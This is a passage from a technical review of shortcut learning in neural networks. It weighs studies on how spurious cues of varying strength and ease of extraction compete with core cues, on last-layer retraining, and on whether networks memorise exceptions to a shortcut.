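A network doesn't always learn the simpler shortcut first. At the start of training, each hidden unit has random weights and fires when more than half of the entries match them. Whether it fires is weakly correlated with the product of any small group of entries, and this correlation shrinks quickly as the group grows. Qiu and colleagues show that the initial gradient on the core entries is proportional to 1/2 times the correlation for the core block, while the gradient on the shortcut's entries is proportional to (λ − 1/2) times the correlation for the shortcut's block. The shortcut's smaller block therefore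 increases its initial gradient, but being right only some of the time reduces it.

The shortcut has the larger gradient only if λ exceeds a threshold that depends on how much simpler the shortcut is than the core cue. For strings of 21 entries and a core cue of ten entries, the standard formula for these relations gives a threshold of about 0.52 for a shortcut of four entries, 0.62 for six and 0.82 for eight. A much easier shortcut therefore has the larger gradient at almost any strength above chance, while one nearly as hard as the core cue must be right most of the time.

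Qiu and colleagues found that the time needed to learn the core cue hardly depended on λ up to about 0.8 and then rose steeply. They suggest that this is due to the threshold just described and to gradient descent having more difficulty unlearning a strong shortcut. The threshold can't explain a bend at 0.8 when the shortcut is much simpler than the core cue, because such a shortcut is ahead from about 0.52 onwards. The factor 4λ(1 − λ) may be enough by itself to explain the rise. If learning time were inversely proportional to the gradient, it would be 1.6 times its value at λ = 0.5 when λ = 0.8, 2.8 times at 0.9, 5 times at 0.95 and 25 times at 0.99.

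The shortcut's difficulty mattered as well as its strength. Simpler shortcuts delayed learning of the core cue for longer, presumably because the network finishes learning them sooner and the gradient towards the core cue drops earlier. But even a shortcut almost as complex as the core cue slowed learning considerably. The effect of difficulty was clearest and most stable in the staircase data. Parity runs varied a lot between random starts when the shortcut was both strong and complex.

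### From a delay to a lasting loss

With unlimited fresh examples, these networks eventually learned the core cue, even at λ = 0.99. Real training sets are finite, though, and when Qiu and colleagues trained on a fixed set of 20,000 parity strings, many runs ended with the core cue poorly learned. With 40,000 strings, a strong shortcut still made the final result worse. The formula covers only training with unlimited fresh examples. With a finite set, a network can also reduce its loss on the exceptions by memorising them, after which the exceptions no longer push it towards the core cue.

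Images gave the same result. Qiu and colleagues built a harder version of the two-image data, in which the core cue was a cat or a dog and the shortcut was a truck or a car that predicted the label correctly in 95% of cases. When the shortcut was uninformative, a network's answers had a correlation of 0.70 with the core cue on balanced test data (85% accuracy). With the 95% shortcut, the correlation fell to 0.375 (69% accuracy). The shortcut greatly reduced accuracy even though it was a photograph of an object and had exceptions.

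### Separate neurons, and a shortcut that stays

Qiu and colleagues also found that some hidden units in the parity and staircase networks put most of their weight on the shortcut's entries throughout training. Others initially weighted neither set of entries more heavily, then gradually shifted their weight towards the core entries. Under simplifying assumptions, the shortcut units receive no gradient towards the core cue late in training, so they take up capacity permanently. If a network has few units, this could prevent it from learning the core cue at all.

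Their evidence for the same split in image networks is weaker. They trained one linear classifier for the core cue and another for the shortcut on a network's last hidden layer, and counted the units to which each gave substantial weight. On Waterbirds, they counted 135 units for the core cue, 72 for the shortcut and 6 for both. The overlap was 5 units on the two-image data and 12 on CelebA. But the image network they describe, ResNet-50, has 2,048 units in that layer, so two random sets of 135 and 72 units would share about five. The overlap expected by chance is about three units on the two-image data and ten on CelebA. The counts are therefore consistent with a network that separates the cues no better than chance.

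At high λ, the network also kept the shortcut after it stopped being useful. A linear classifier could still read the shortcut easily from the network, and the shortcut's weights in the last layer stayed large even with a penalty on large weights. At λ around 0.6, the shortcut became harder to read as the network came to rely on the core cue.

When a network already gives every example a core score, adding a shortcut score still reduces the loss on the many examples in which the cues agree. If the core score is large, the shortcut score adds only a little loss on the exceptions. Qiu and colleagues write that the best shortcut score goes to zero as the core score becomes infinite. However, minimising their loss at any large finite core score gives a shortcut score of half of log(λ/(1 − λ)), which is 1.47 at λ = 0.95. Such a network answers the exceptions correctly, but less confidently than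 the other examples. The shortcut could still decide the answer on a blurred photograph, where the core score is small.

### Retraining only the last layer

If a network has learned the core cue but gives the shortcut too much weight, changing only the last layer's weights should repair it. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with a method they call deep feature reweighting. Like linear decoding, it trains a new last layer on the network's existing features, using a small training set in which every combination of label and shortcut is equally common. The new layer then replaces the original one.

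Their three two-image datasets all have a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half. The bottom half sets the label and is, depending on the dataset, a handwritten 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck. They trained a small network, ResNet-20, from random starting weights for 500 passes, with the digit matching the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the images. At 100%, accuracy on images whose halves disagreed was 0%. At 95% and 99%, the retrained layer came close to the accuracy of a network trained and tested on the bottom halves alone. If they used all 10,000 car and truck training images and set aside a fifth, the network had about 80 exceptions to learn from at 99%.

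Kirichenko and colleagues point out a flaw in the simpler test of blanking out the digit. A 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0, so a network may treat an empty top half as evidence for a 1.

They also ran a control that many such studies lack. They trained networks on the shortcut digits alone, so the networks never saw the core cue, and then retrained the last layer on the full images. The accuracy was 92.5% for 7 against 9, 92.1% for coats against dresses and 61.4% for cars against trucks. General-purpose detectors for edges and strokes are evidently enough for high accuracy on the easier tasks. At shortcut strengths of 95% and 99%, the networks trained on both halves did better than this control on all three datasets. With the perfect shortcut, they did better only for 7 against 9 (99%, compared with 92% for the control).

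The control also helps interpret the networks that Yunis trained on perfect digits. A classifier using their representations could tell cars from trucks with 65.1% accuracy, only slightly above the 61.4% that Kirichenko and colleagues got from a network trained on digits alone. The comparison is rough because the networks were different, but it suggests that perfect digits left almost nothing about vehicles in the representation. The two views agree about this case but disagree about how much we can infer from it about the others.

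On Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues varied how strongly the background correlated with the label, and tested the networks on both ordinary pictures and birds against plain grey.

| Background right in training | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary pictures | Worst-group accuracy, birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Reliance on the background rose sharply with its strength, while the ability to recognise a bird on grey hardly changed. The pattern was the same when the roles were swapped and the background was the core cue. These networks had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, before they saw any Waterbirds data. Under the formula, a perfectly predictive background leaves no lasting gradient towards the bird, yet accuracy on grey was as good at a background strength of 100% as at 50%. The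 network must therefore have learned most of what it needed before training on Waterbirds. Qiu and colleagues report that networks with random starting weights fail to learn the birds in Waterbirds at all. The table is good evidence that a shortcut can determine the answers of a network that recognises the core cue, but it provides little evidence on whether shortcuts hinder a network from learning that cue.

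Retraining the last layer also worked on the benchmarks with natural shortcuts. The table compares it with ordinary training and with group DRO, the method from Sagawa and colleagues that trains on whichever group currently has the highest loss.

| Dataset | Ordinary training, worst group | After retraining the last layer | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
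| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

The gains came with a drop in average accuracy, from 0.7 points on MultiNLI to 4.9 on CivilComments. Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, whereas retraining needs group labels only for the small balanced set.

*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* used the same procedure to test why methods like group DRO help. On Waterbirds, ordinary training got 68.8% on the worst group and group DRO got 90.6%. Once each network had a new last layer, ordinary training got 91.1% and group DRO got 90%. Across six datasets, including satellite photographs and chest X-rays, no method designed to resist shortcuts beat ordinary training by more than one or two points after the last layer was replaced. So these methods mainly change how much weight the last layer gives to each cue and hardly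 improve the representation beneath it. The quality of that representation depended much more on the choice of network and its earlier training, and it rose with the network's ordinary accuracy.

This is strong evidence that natural shortcuts don't usually erase the core cue from a network. But it can't show that the shortcut did no damage, because every method compared was trained on data containing the shortcut. The comparison lacks a network trained on the same task without the shortcut, which is easy to arrange when shortcuts are planted but hard when they are natural.

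Where that comparison exists, retraining often closes only part of the gap. On the cat and dog data of Qiu and colleagues, it raised the correlation with the core cue from 0.375 to 0.55, about halfway to 0.70. Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar pattern in networks trained on ImageNet, which tend to rely on an object's texture when texture and shape conflict. Such a network classified 21.4% of conflicting pictures by shape. Retraining the last layer on pictures with scrambled textures raised this to 34%, while training the whole network on them raised it to 81.4%.

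*Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) finds that single units in the last layer of an image network often carry information about both cues, and it attributes the shortfall to this mixing. A new last layer has to keep the shortcut along with the core cue or lose part of both. To avoid this, the paper intervenes one step earlier, before the network averages over the whole picture, when the bird and the background are still in different places. If such mixing is common, the clear split between core units and shortcut units that Qiu and colleagues saw in their small networks does not carry over to image networks.

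### A shortcut that only narrows the choice

In all of these experiments, the shortcut corresponded to a single label. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (Du, 2023) tested a shortcut that only narrows the options. The network had to classify images as cars, trucks, cats or dogs. A handwritten 1 accompanied every car and cat, and a different digit accompanied every truck and dog. The digit therefore left two possible labels, and the network needed the picture to choose between them.

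Du then tested the network on every combination of digit and picture. When the image contained a 1, the network predicted "car" or "cat" 99.73% of the time and labeled 99% of dogs as cats. Its overall accuracy was 49.24%, but it chose the right broad class, vehicle or animal, 96.83% of the time, close to the 98.30% of a network trained without digits.

The gradient argument explains both numbers if we apply it to each distinction separately. The digit doesn't help tell a car from a cat, so the full gradient remains for that distinction, but it always tells a cat from a dog correctly, so the gradient there fades to nothing. A single dataset can therefore leave one part of the core cue untouched and suppress another part completely. In the photograph example, if grass narrowed the choice to cows, sheep and horses, a network would learn how a cow's shape differs from a sheep's but would get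 no gradient for learning how it differs from a camel's.

Retraining the last layer raised Du's overall accuracy to 68.12%, compared with 87.75% for the network trained without digits. Within the right broad class, accuracy was about 70%, compared with 89%, and guessing gives 50%. Retraining therefore recovered roughly half of the accuracy lost to the shortcut. Some of this recovery may come from detectors the network built to tell vehicles from animals, since Du did not run a control like the one by Kirichenko and colleagues. Du also warns that such extreme hierarchies may be hard to find outside constructed data.

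### Decodable but faint

A cue can be easy to decode and still play a small part in the representation. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to report two independent properties of a string of 32 bits, each through its own output. The easy property was the value of one bit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other bits was odd. The networks reported both perfectly on new data.

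Lampinen and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in the last hidden layer each property explained. The easy property explained far more, and its share kept growing while the network was learning the hard one. When they kept only the two directions along which the representation varied most, accuracy on the easy property didn't drop, but accuracy on the hard one fell to chance. Recovering the hard property took at least four directions. The gap narrowed but didn't close when the network was trained on the hard property first.

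A cue's share of the representation affects how much a later classifier relies on it. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the finished representations to predict a label that both properties predicted equally well. When both were weak predictors, the classifiers relied on them equally. As both became stronger predictors, the classifiers relied more on the easy property, even though the hard one was fully present in the representation and just as useful. Ordinary last-layer training on data with a strong shortcut may therefore neglect a core cue that the classifier would use if trained on balanced data.

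The effect is not universal. With one common optimiser and moderate dropout, which switches off units at random during training, the small networks slightly favoured the hard property. In pictures of single objects, ResNets represented shape more strongly than colour although they learned colour first, while other convolutional networks favoured colour. The main experiments also gave each property its own task, so learning one could not reduce the gradient for the other. The gap still appeared, although the two properties were equally frequent and equally useful and differed only in how hard they were to compute.

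## The view that ease of learning matters more than correlation strength

The factor 4λ(1 − λ) depends only on how often the shortcut is right, so it is the same for a patch of colour and an intricate pattern that are right equally often. The third view gives more weight to how easily a network can extract each cue. On this view, a network can rely on a very easy shortcut instead of a hard core cue even when the shortcut is often wrong.

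### An 80% cue that beat a 90% cue

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained a small network on strings of 32 bits. The first 16 bits carried an easy cue that a single linear layer can extract, and the other 16 carried a hard cue based on an exclusive-or, which no single linear layer can compute. They fixed the hard cue's agreement with the label at 90% and varied the easy cue's agreement between 50% and 100%. To measure reliance on one cue, they tested the network on data in which the other cue was uninformative.

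When the easy cue was a poor predictor, the network used the hard one, so the 256 training examples were enough to learn the hard cue. But when the easy cue was right 80% of the time, the network relied on it over the hard cue, which was right 90% of the time. That is the wrong choice however the two cues' errors overlap, because the hard cue is right more often on the examples where the cues disagree.

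The hard cue was also weaker in the network's representation. Hermann and Lampinen could decode it reliably from the last hidden layer only in networks that were using it, and nonlinear decoders did little better. On Waterbirds and CelebA, by contrast, retraining the last layer recovered most of the core cue. But those networks were pretrained on ImageNet, while Hermann and Lampinen's started from random weights and trained on 256 examples.

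Hermann and Lampinen also looked for a way to predict which cue a network would favour. They made images of objects that varied in colour, shape and texture, and applied linear decoding to two untrained image networks. Colour was the easiest property to decode, then shape, then texture. They then trained the networks on images in which two of these properties predicted the label perfectly. The trained networks represented colour better than shape, and shape better than texture, matching the order before training. The less favoured cue was sometimes harder to decode than before training.

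In another of their image experiments, the easy cue had less effect. One property set the label, and a second matched it in 10% to 90% of the images. The property that set the label always became easier to decode than in the untrained network, unless it was already at the maximum. So training did not suppress a perfect cue when an imperfect one was also present, as the exceptions view predicts. The 80% cue won in a different setting, where the hard cue was itself wrong a tenth of the time.

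### Equally good cues

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) made the cues equally predictive by giving each class its own colour, shape and size in the training images, so any one cue was enough to identify the class. They then tested the networks on mismatched combinations. For example, a small blue triangle might belong to class 1 by size, class 2 by shape and class 3 by colour, so the network's answer shows which cue it is using.

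One study trained a fully connected network, a ResNet and a vision transformer, with ten random starts each, on drawings that varied in colour, scale, shape and orientation. All three relied on colour far more than on any other cue. The fully connected network and the transformer followed colour almost perfectly and scored at chance, 33.3%, on the other cues. The ResNet also learned some scale, shape and orientation, in that order. When colour no longer predicted the label, scale became the dominant cue.

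To measure ease of learning separately, Scimeca and colleagues looked for the smallest ResNet that could fit the training labels from one cue with less than 1% error. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600. Orientation needed more than 273,000, which was more than any network they tried had. This ranking matches the order in which networks prefer the cues. Their explanation is that many more settings of the weights produce simple functions than complicated ones, so training is more likely to end at a simple one.

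They checked this by taking a network that relied on one cue, disturbing its weights and training it again. Networks that began with colour returned to colour even after large disturbances, and networks that began with another cue drifted towards colour. But reliance on shape was more stable than reliance on scale, the reverse of their order in the other two rankings, so the account fits the cues at the ends of the rankings better than those in the middle.

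On face photographs, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, when all three predicted the label equally well. None of the three accounted for all of the networks' correct answers, and Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the networks also used some unlabelled cue.

The starvation argument implies that one of several redundant cues will suppress the rest, and Scimeca and colleagues add evidence about which one. Because every cue in these experiments was perfectly predictive, the results can't show that ease of learning outweighs predictiveness.

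### Setting ease and predictiveness separately

Hermann and colleagues varied ease of learning and correlation strength independently in their 2023 experiments. Each example starts from two numbers, z_s for the shortcut and z_c for the core cue. Given the label y (+1 or −1), each number follows a normal distribution with mean yμ and variance 1. A cue's predictiveness is ρ = Φ(μ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so a 90% cue has μ = 1.28 and an 85% cue has μ = 1.04. Within each class, the two numbers have a correlation of 0.6.

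The network never receives these numbers directly. Its input is a list of 100 values,

x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c,

where w_s and w_c are random directions of length 1 and the α's are the amplification factors. Since only their ratio matters, Hermann and colleagues varied α_s/α_c from 1 up to 64. They held the core cue at 90% and gave the shortcut any strength between 50% and 90%.

The best classifier uses both numbers. With the shortcut at 85%, it gives the core cue about 2.5 times as much weight as the shortcut. At 80% the ratio is almost 11. Hermann and colleagues fitted this optimal classifier with linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for normally distributed classes. They then ran the trained network and the optimal classifier on 900 evenly spaced combinations of z_s and z_c, and scored how closely each classifier's answers followed the sign of each cue. The resulting reliance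 score is +1 for a classifier that uses only the shortcut and −1 for one that uses only the core cue. The shortcut bias is the network's score minus the optimal classifier's score.

Hermann and colleagues' main experiment used fully connected networks with eight layers of 128 units and 3,200 training examples. When both cues were right 90% of the time, the networks favoured the amplified one. If the shortcut was amplified enough, the networks favoured it even when it was less predictive than the core cue. One of the networks shown had a bias of 0.53. The pattern held when the researchers changed the correlation between the cues to 0.4 or 0.8. They trained with squared error instead of cross-entropy, so the result does not depend on how cross-entropy discounts confident examples.

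The bias also depended on architecture. With a shortcut at 85% and an amplification ratio of 64, deeper networks had a larger bias. At a ratio of 32, with both cues at 90%, networks with ReLU or tanh units had a larger bias than linear networks of the same size.

Nesting had a similar effect. When the two cues had the same scale but the core cue was nested more deeply, the trained networks favoured the shortcut.

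Linear networks showed only a small bias in the data of Hermann and colleagues, where the classes overlap and there are many more examples than inputs. Under these conditions, a linear fit can cancel any stretching of the shortcut by shrinking a weight, without penalty. Stretching did give the shortcut an advantage in the linear classifiers of Holstege and colleagues, because the training they studied favoured small weights.

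### The kernel calculation

Hermann and colleagues also derived the difference between linear and ReLU networks mathematically. Training a very wide network is approximately the same as regression with a fixed function k(x, x′), called the neural tangent kernel, which describes how much a training step on input x′ changes the output for input x. For a linear network, k is the dot product of the two inputs. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, they approximated it by

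k(x, x′) ≈ 0.265 · ‖x‖ ‖x′‖ · (1 + cos θ)²,

where θ is the angle between the inputs.

They then changed the scale of one cue slightly and calculated how well the new prediction function aligned with the old one. The sensitivity ζ_i is a derivative of that alignment with respect to the scale of cue i. A network has no availability bias if the sensitivities to the two cues are equal in size at every order of derivative. For the linear kernel they always are. For the ReLU kernel they are equal up to the eighth derivative, and at the ninth

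|ζ₁| − |ζ₂| = (5670 / ‖Aμ‖¹⁸) · (a₁a₂μ₁μ₂)⁸ · (a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²).

Here a₁ and a₂ are the scales of the two cues, and ‖Aμ‖ is the length of the vector (a₁μ₁, a₂μ₂). Every factor except the last is positive, so the network is more sensitive to whichever cue has the larger product of scale and mean. If the cues are equally predictive, that is the cue with the larger scale. Otherwise, a larger scale can make up for a lower mean. With the means from the paper's synthetic data, the network becomes more sensitive to a shortcut that is right 85% of the time than to a 90% core cue once the shortcut's scale is 1.24 times as large. A 70% shortcut needs a scale 2.4 times as large, and a 60% shortcut needs one 5.1 times as large.

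These thresholds are easy to overinterpret because the formula gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size. The derivation also assumes that the cues' variance is close to zero, and a cue whose values hardly vary around +μ and −μ almost never has the wrong sign. The theorem therefore strictly covers only two nearly perfect cues that differ in the distance between their class means. Applying it to cues that are right 60% or 85% of the time is an extrapolation, and the evidence for it comes from the experiments.

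Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, criticise the same assumption, on the grounds that natural images are widely scattered. They analyse linear networks trained on clusters of examples, such as cows on grass and cows on sand. For clusters whose centres lie at right angles to one another, the weight that the best linear fit gives to a cluster's direction is, up to its sign,

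w = πm / (σ² + πm²),

where π is the cluster's share of the data, m is the distance of its centre from zero and σ² is the variance. Take m = 1, a common cluster with 47.5% of the data and a rare one with 2.5%. With a variance of 0.1, the weights are 0.83 and 0.20. With a variance of 0.001, they are 0.998 and 0.96, so the advantage of the common cluster nearly disappears. Frequency therefore affects even a linear network once the data is noisy. This doesn't contradict the theorem for linear networks, because Lim and colleagues describe the best linear fit, and the bias score of Hermann and colleagues counts only reliance beyond the optimum. But it does mean that the theory with almost no variance leaves out a way in which correlation strength matters.

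### Circles, birds and smiles

To test amplification in images, Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square in each image and let the colour of each encode one of the two numbers. The circle was the shortcut and covered up to five times as many pixels as the square. When both cues were 90% predictive, a ResNet-18's bias towards the circle grew with the circle's size. When the circle was less predictive than the square but four times as large, the network was still biased towards it. Backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than the animal does, which could be one reason networks use backgrounds.

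The next experiments used photographs. Training sets of 1,200 images were drawn from Waterbirds so that the bird agreed with the label 99% of the time, while the background's agreement with the label varied. As the background became more predictive, accuracy rose on pictures where bird and background agreed and fell on pictures where they conflicted. The gap between the two accuracies was much larger than for an optimal classifier. The same happened with CelebA faces when the label was "attractive" and the other cue was whether the person was smiling. Raters may find smiling faces more attractive, though, so it is less clear that smiling is a shortcut in that case.

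Hermann and colleagues concluded that the background must be more available than the bird, because predictiveness could not explain the network's excess reliance on the background. But the optimal classifier is given both cues directly, while the network has to learn what a waterbird looks like from 1,200 photographs. Qiu and colleagues reported that networks with random starting weights do not learn the birds in Waterbirds at all. The excess reliance could therefore come largely from too little data about birds. The background would still be more available in Hermann and colleagues' sense, but a larger training set might shrink the difference.

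Their direct changes to the images are better evidence. Accuracy on the conflicting pictures rose when they enlarged the bird, and also when they turned the background grey, blurred it, added noise or blanked out parts of it. A similar pattern appeared when they trained only a new last layer on a network pretrained on ImageNet. Some of these changes also reduce how much the background reveals about the label. The most extreme version of one test blanks out all eight squares around the bird, which leaves no background to use. Turning the background grey is a cleaner test because a lake is still recognisable without colour.

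### Measuring ease before the cues compete

BERT (2018) relied on a natural shortcut despite exceptions to it in the training data. In MultiNLI, a sentence usually follows from another that contains all its words. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier example in which BERT predicted that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer". About 10% of the training pairs with this overlap contradicted the rule, yet BERT failed systematically on test pairs that broke it. Other researchers had decoded who did what to whom from BERT's representation with more than 90% accuracy.

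Lovering and colleagues proposed that a cue's influence depends on the share of exceptions in the training data and how easy the cue is to extract. They measured ease with a method that Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, had introduced for studying representations. A classifier learns to detect the cue from a growing number of examples, and at each stage it predicts the next batch. The cue's description length is the classifier's total prediction loss, in bits, so it is short for a cue that the classifier learns quickly and accurately.

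In the first experiment, a small recurrent network classified sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was the presence of the number 2, with a description length of about 0.4 kilobits. The experiment covered four core cues, with exceptions replacing 0% to 50% of the 200,000 training examples. When the core cue was the presence of the number 1 (0.29 kilobits), the network made no errors once exceptions made up 0.1% of the data. When the core cue was that the first and last numbers match (398 kilobits), the network still failed on exceptions even when they made up a large share of the data.

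The second case may not be suppression, because the network apparently had great trouble learning to compare the first and last numbers even without a shortcut. Sending 200,000 yes-or-no labels with no model takes 200 kilobits, so a description length of 398 kilobits means the classifier's predictions were worse than guessing. Lovering and colleagues attribute this to overfitting.

Lovering and colleagues' experiments on English sentences avoid this problem. They generated 20 training sets for judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The core cue was a grammatical rule, such as agreement between subject and verb, and the shortcut was a simpler feature, such as the sentence's length, its tense or a particular word. BERT and T5, a 2019 language model, learned every core cue with more than 99% accuracy when tested on that cue alone. For each training set, they then found the smallest share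 of exceptions at which the model performed almost perfectly.

The easier the core cue was relative to the shortcut, the fewer exceptions the models needed to learn it. The rank correlation between relative ease and exceptions needed was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ranking. For most models, relative ease predicted the result better than the ease of either cue alone. T5 learned the core cue even with no exceptions in the training data when it was the easier of the two, but needed exceptions in a large share of the data when it was much harder.

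So exceptions were not always necessary, and a small share of them was not always sufficient. Lovering and colleagues note that their correlations do not establish that models use a feature because it is easier to extract. They suggest testing this by first training a model on a related task that makes the core cue easier to extract. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports the same kind of bias when language models learn from rewards instead of labelled answers.

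If these results carry over to natural data, we cannot tell from a dataset's correlation strength alone whether a network will learn the core cue. Two datasets could each have 10% exceptions to the shortcut, and a network might learn the core cue in one but ignore it in the other because the second dataset's shortcut is far easier to extract. Adding exceptions would still help, but the number needed would depend on how much easier the shortcut is to extract than the core cue, and we cannot measure that by counting examples.

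### Whether "availability" explains anything

Hermann and colleagues hypothesized that amplification and nesting make a cue available, and for brevity they called these two factors availability. Their experiments show that the factors change what a network relies on, but they don't show whether grass and the shape of a cow differ in the same way, or by how much. A ratio of 64 is a setting on the researchers' own scale, and no one has established which ratio, if any, corresponds to a real background.

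The claim can also become circular. In the Waterbirds experiment, availability means whatever part of the model's reliance on a cue is not explained by the cue's predictiveness, so it explains the rest by definition. The claim is testable only if someone measures ease separately, before the cues compete, and then predicts the winner. Decodability in an untrained network, the size of the smallest sufficient network and description length all meet that condition, and all three predicted the results reasonably well. Description length comes closest to being circular, since Lovering and colleagues measured it by training the whole model on each cue. Their result shows that a cue learned quickly on its own tends to win in competition, but not why it is learned quickly.

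These tests used drawings or sentences that the researchers generated. Lim and colleagues came closer to natural data by measuring availability in Waterbirds, CelebA and three other image datasets. They scored each cue by how well it lined up with the directions that the kernel learns fastest. The shortcuts were less predictive than the core cues but more available. However, in the paper's analysis of linear networks, a direction becomes faster to learn when more examples share it. A shortcut that agrees with the label more often would therefore count as more available, so the measure mixes ease with correlation strength.

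Researchers also have no agreed definition of a simple cue. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, lists at least seven, including definitions based on the number of straight pieces in the cue's boundary, its frequency content and the number of parameters a model needs to learn it. Paren expects these definitions to agree in practice, except in specially constructed cases, but does not test this. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) argues that a cue can be called a shortcut only in comparison with another cue.

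How easy a cue is to learn may also depend on the network. Scimeca and colleagues found the same order of preference in three architectures, but their cues differed widely in difficulty, from colour to orientation. Paren trained Transformers and fully connected networks on cues whose noise and difficulty he could set, with longer bit strings making a cue harder. The Transformers did better on noisy cues but did poorly on complex ones, even when those were highly predictive. The fully connected networks showed the opposite pattern, and improved steadily on complex cues as the training set grew. Paren's Transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and used different regularisation, so architecture alone may not explain the contrast.

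## Whether a few exceptions are learned from or memorised

Lovering and colleagues counted exceptions as a share of the training data, and the factor 4λ(1 − λ) also depends only on that share. If the shortcut is right 95% of the time, the factor is 0.19 whether the training set has 5,000 photographs, 250 of them exceptions, or 5 million, with 250,000 exceptions. But a large network can memorise 250 photographs individually, using a fence post in one and a shadow in another, and those photographs then no longer push it to learn the shape of a cow. Memorising 250,000 photographs this way takes far more capacity.

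The remaining gradient from the exceptions can therefore lead a network to learn the core cue or to memorise the exceptions. The networks that Shah and colleagues trained with a noisy linear cue seem to have memorised them.

### Right in training, wrong on new exceptions

A network that has memorised its exceptions classifies them correctly in training but misclassifies similar examples in new data. The BERT model described earlier did this on MultiNLI's worst group. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports the same pattern in image classifiers, which often reached perfect training accuracy on the rare groups but did consistently poorly on them in validation and test data.

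Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, measured how this depends on model size. They trained image networks of increasing width to recognise blond hair in CelebA, and gave the rare groups extra weight in the loss. The narrowest network got 12.4% of its worst group wrong in training and 25.6% wrong on new photographs. The widest networks made no training errors but got more than 60% of the worst group wrong on new photographs, despite better average accuracy. The effect was milder on Waterbirds, where a small classifier had a worst-group error of 26.6% and classifiers large enough to fit every training example had at least 42.4%. Without the extra weight, the worst group did badly at every size.

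*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) uses memorisation to find the exceptions. It applies the same disturbance to every training image and records where a fully trained network changes its answer, on the reasoning that a fit tailored to one image breaks easily. Retraining with more weight on those images raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true groups were known. The method finds many exceptions, but it is weaker evidence that the network memorised them. A network that uses both cues also has lower scores on exceptions, where the cues favour different answers, so a small disturbance could flip those answers even without memorisation.

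### Counting what a network would have to memorise

Sagawa and colleagues suggest that a large network learns whichever solution requires memorising the fewest examples. Their simulated data has 3,000 examples, 300 of them exceptions, and represents each cue with 100 noisy numbers. The shortcut can be read almost perfectly from its numbers, but the core cue's numbers are so noisy that averaging all 100 gives the right label only 84% of the time. A model that follows the shortcut therefore has to memorise the 300 exceptions, whereas one that follows the core cue has to memorise about 480 examples. The largest models followed the shortcut and had an error of about 55% on the worst group, compared with 28.5% for the best small model. When half the examples were exceptions, a model following the shortcut would have had to memorise 1,500, and the largest models did best.

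They proved a version of this for a linear classifier with many random extra inputs. The noise in each example is nearly at right angles to the noise in every other, so the classifier can put weight on one example's noise with almost no effect on its outputs for the rest. Training favours small weights. The squared size of the weights needs to be no more than a constant plus an amount proportional to the number of exceptions if the classifier uses the shortcut, but it is at least proportional to the size of the whole training set if the classifier uses the noisy core cue.

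Both amounts grow at the same rate if the dataset grows and the share of exceptions stays the same. By this argument, 250,000 exceptions in 5 million examples are no better than 250 in 5,000, unless the model is too small to memorise the larger set. The proof itself covers an extreme case, with at most one exception in 2,001 examples.

In their most useful experiment for this dispute, Sagawa and colleagues cut CelebA down to 3.4% of its size by removing examples at random from the larger groups until all four were as small as the group of blond men. A large network trained on what remained had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with more than 60% after training on the full dataset. Both training sets contained the same 1,387 blond men, so their number can't explain the improvement. Giving them extra weight in the full dataset had not worked. In the linear case, this is because extra weight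 doesn't change the rule that training approaches once the model can fit every example.

### Failure with a perfect core cue

The counting argument relies on a noisy core cue. If the animal's shape always gave the right answer, a network that used shape would have nothing to memorise, and the shortcut should lose. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) begin with this case in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They reduce the photographs to two numbers, one for shape and one for background, so that every cow or camel falls on one of four points. Gradient descent drifts towards the smallest-weights rule described in the first section, usually called the largest-margin rule. An example's margin is its score on the correct side. In this setting the rule ignores the background, however often the background is right. Linear classifiers trained on real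 images nevertheless used the shortcut, and Nagarajan and colleagues trace this to two separate causes.

They call the first geometric skew. On handwritten digits and on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, they found that separating more examples takes larger weights, possibly because a larger sample contains more odd cases. Let ‖w_all‖ be the size of the smallest weights that separate the whole training set by the core cue, and ‖w_min‖ the size needed for the exceptions alone. A classifier can pay for ‖w_all‖, or it can let the shortcut handle the agreeing examples and pay only for ‖w_min‖. For a shortcut with values +1 and −1, the weight w_sp that the largest-margin rule gives to the shortcut satisfies

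1 − 2√(‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖) ≤ w_sp ≤ ‖w_all‖/‖w_min‖ − 1.

If the exceptions need a hundredth of the weight that the full set needs, w_sp is at least 0.8. Reversing the shortcut then lowers a score by at least 1.6, which is enough to turn a score of 1 into a wrong answer. If the exceptions need nine tenths of the weight, w_sp is at most 0.11.

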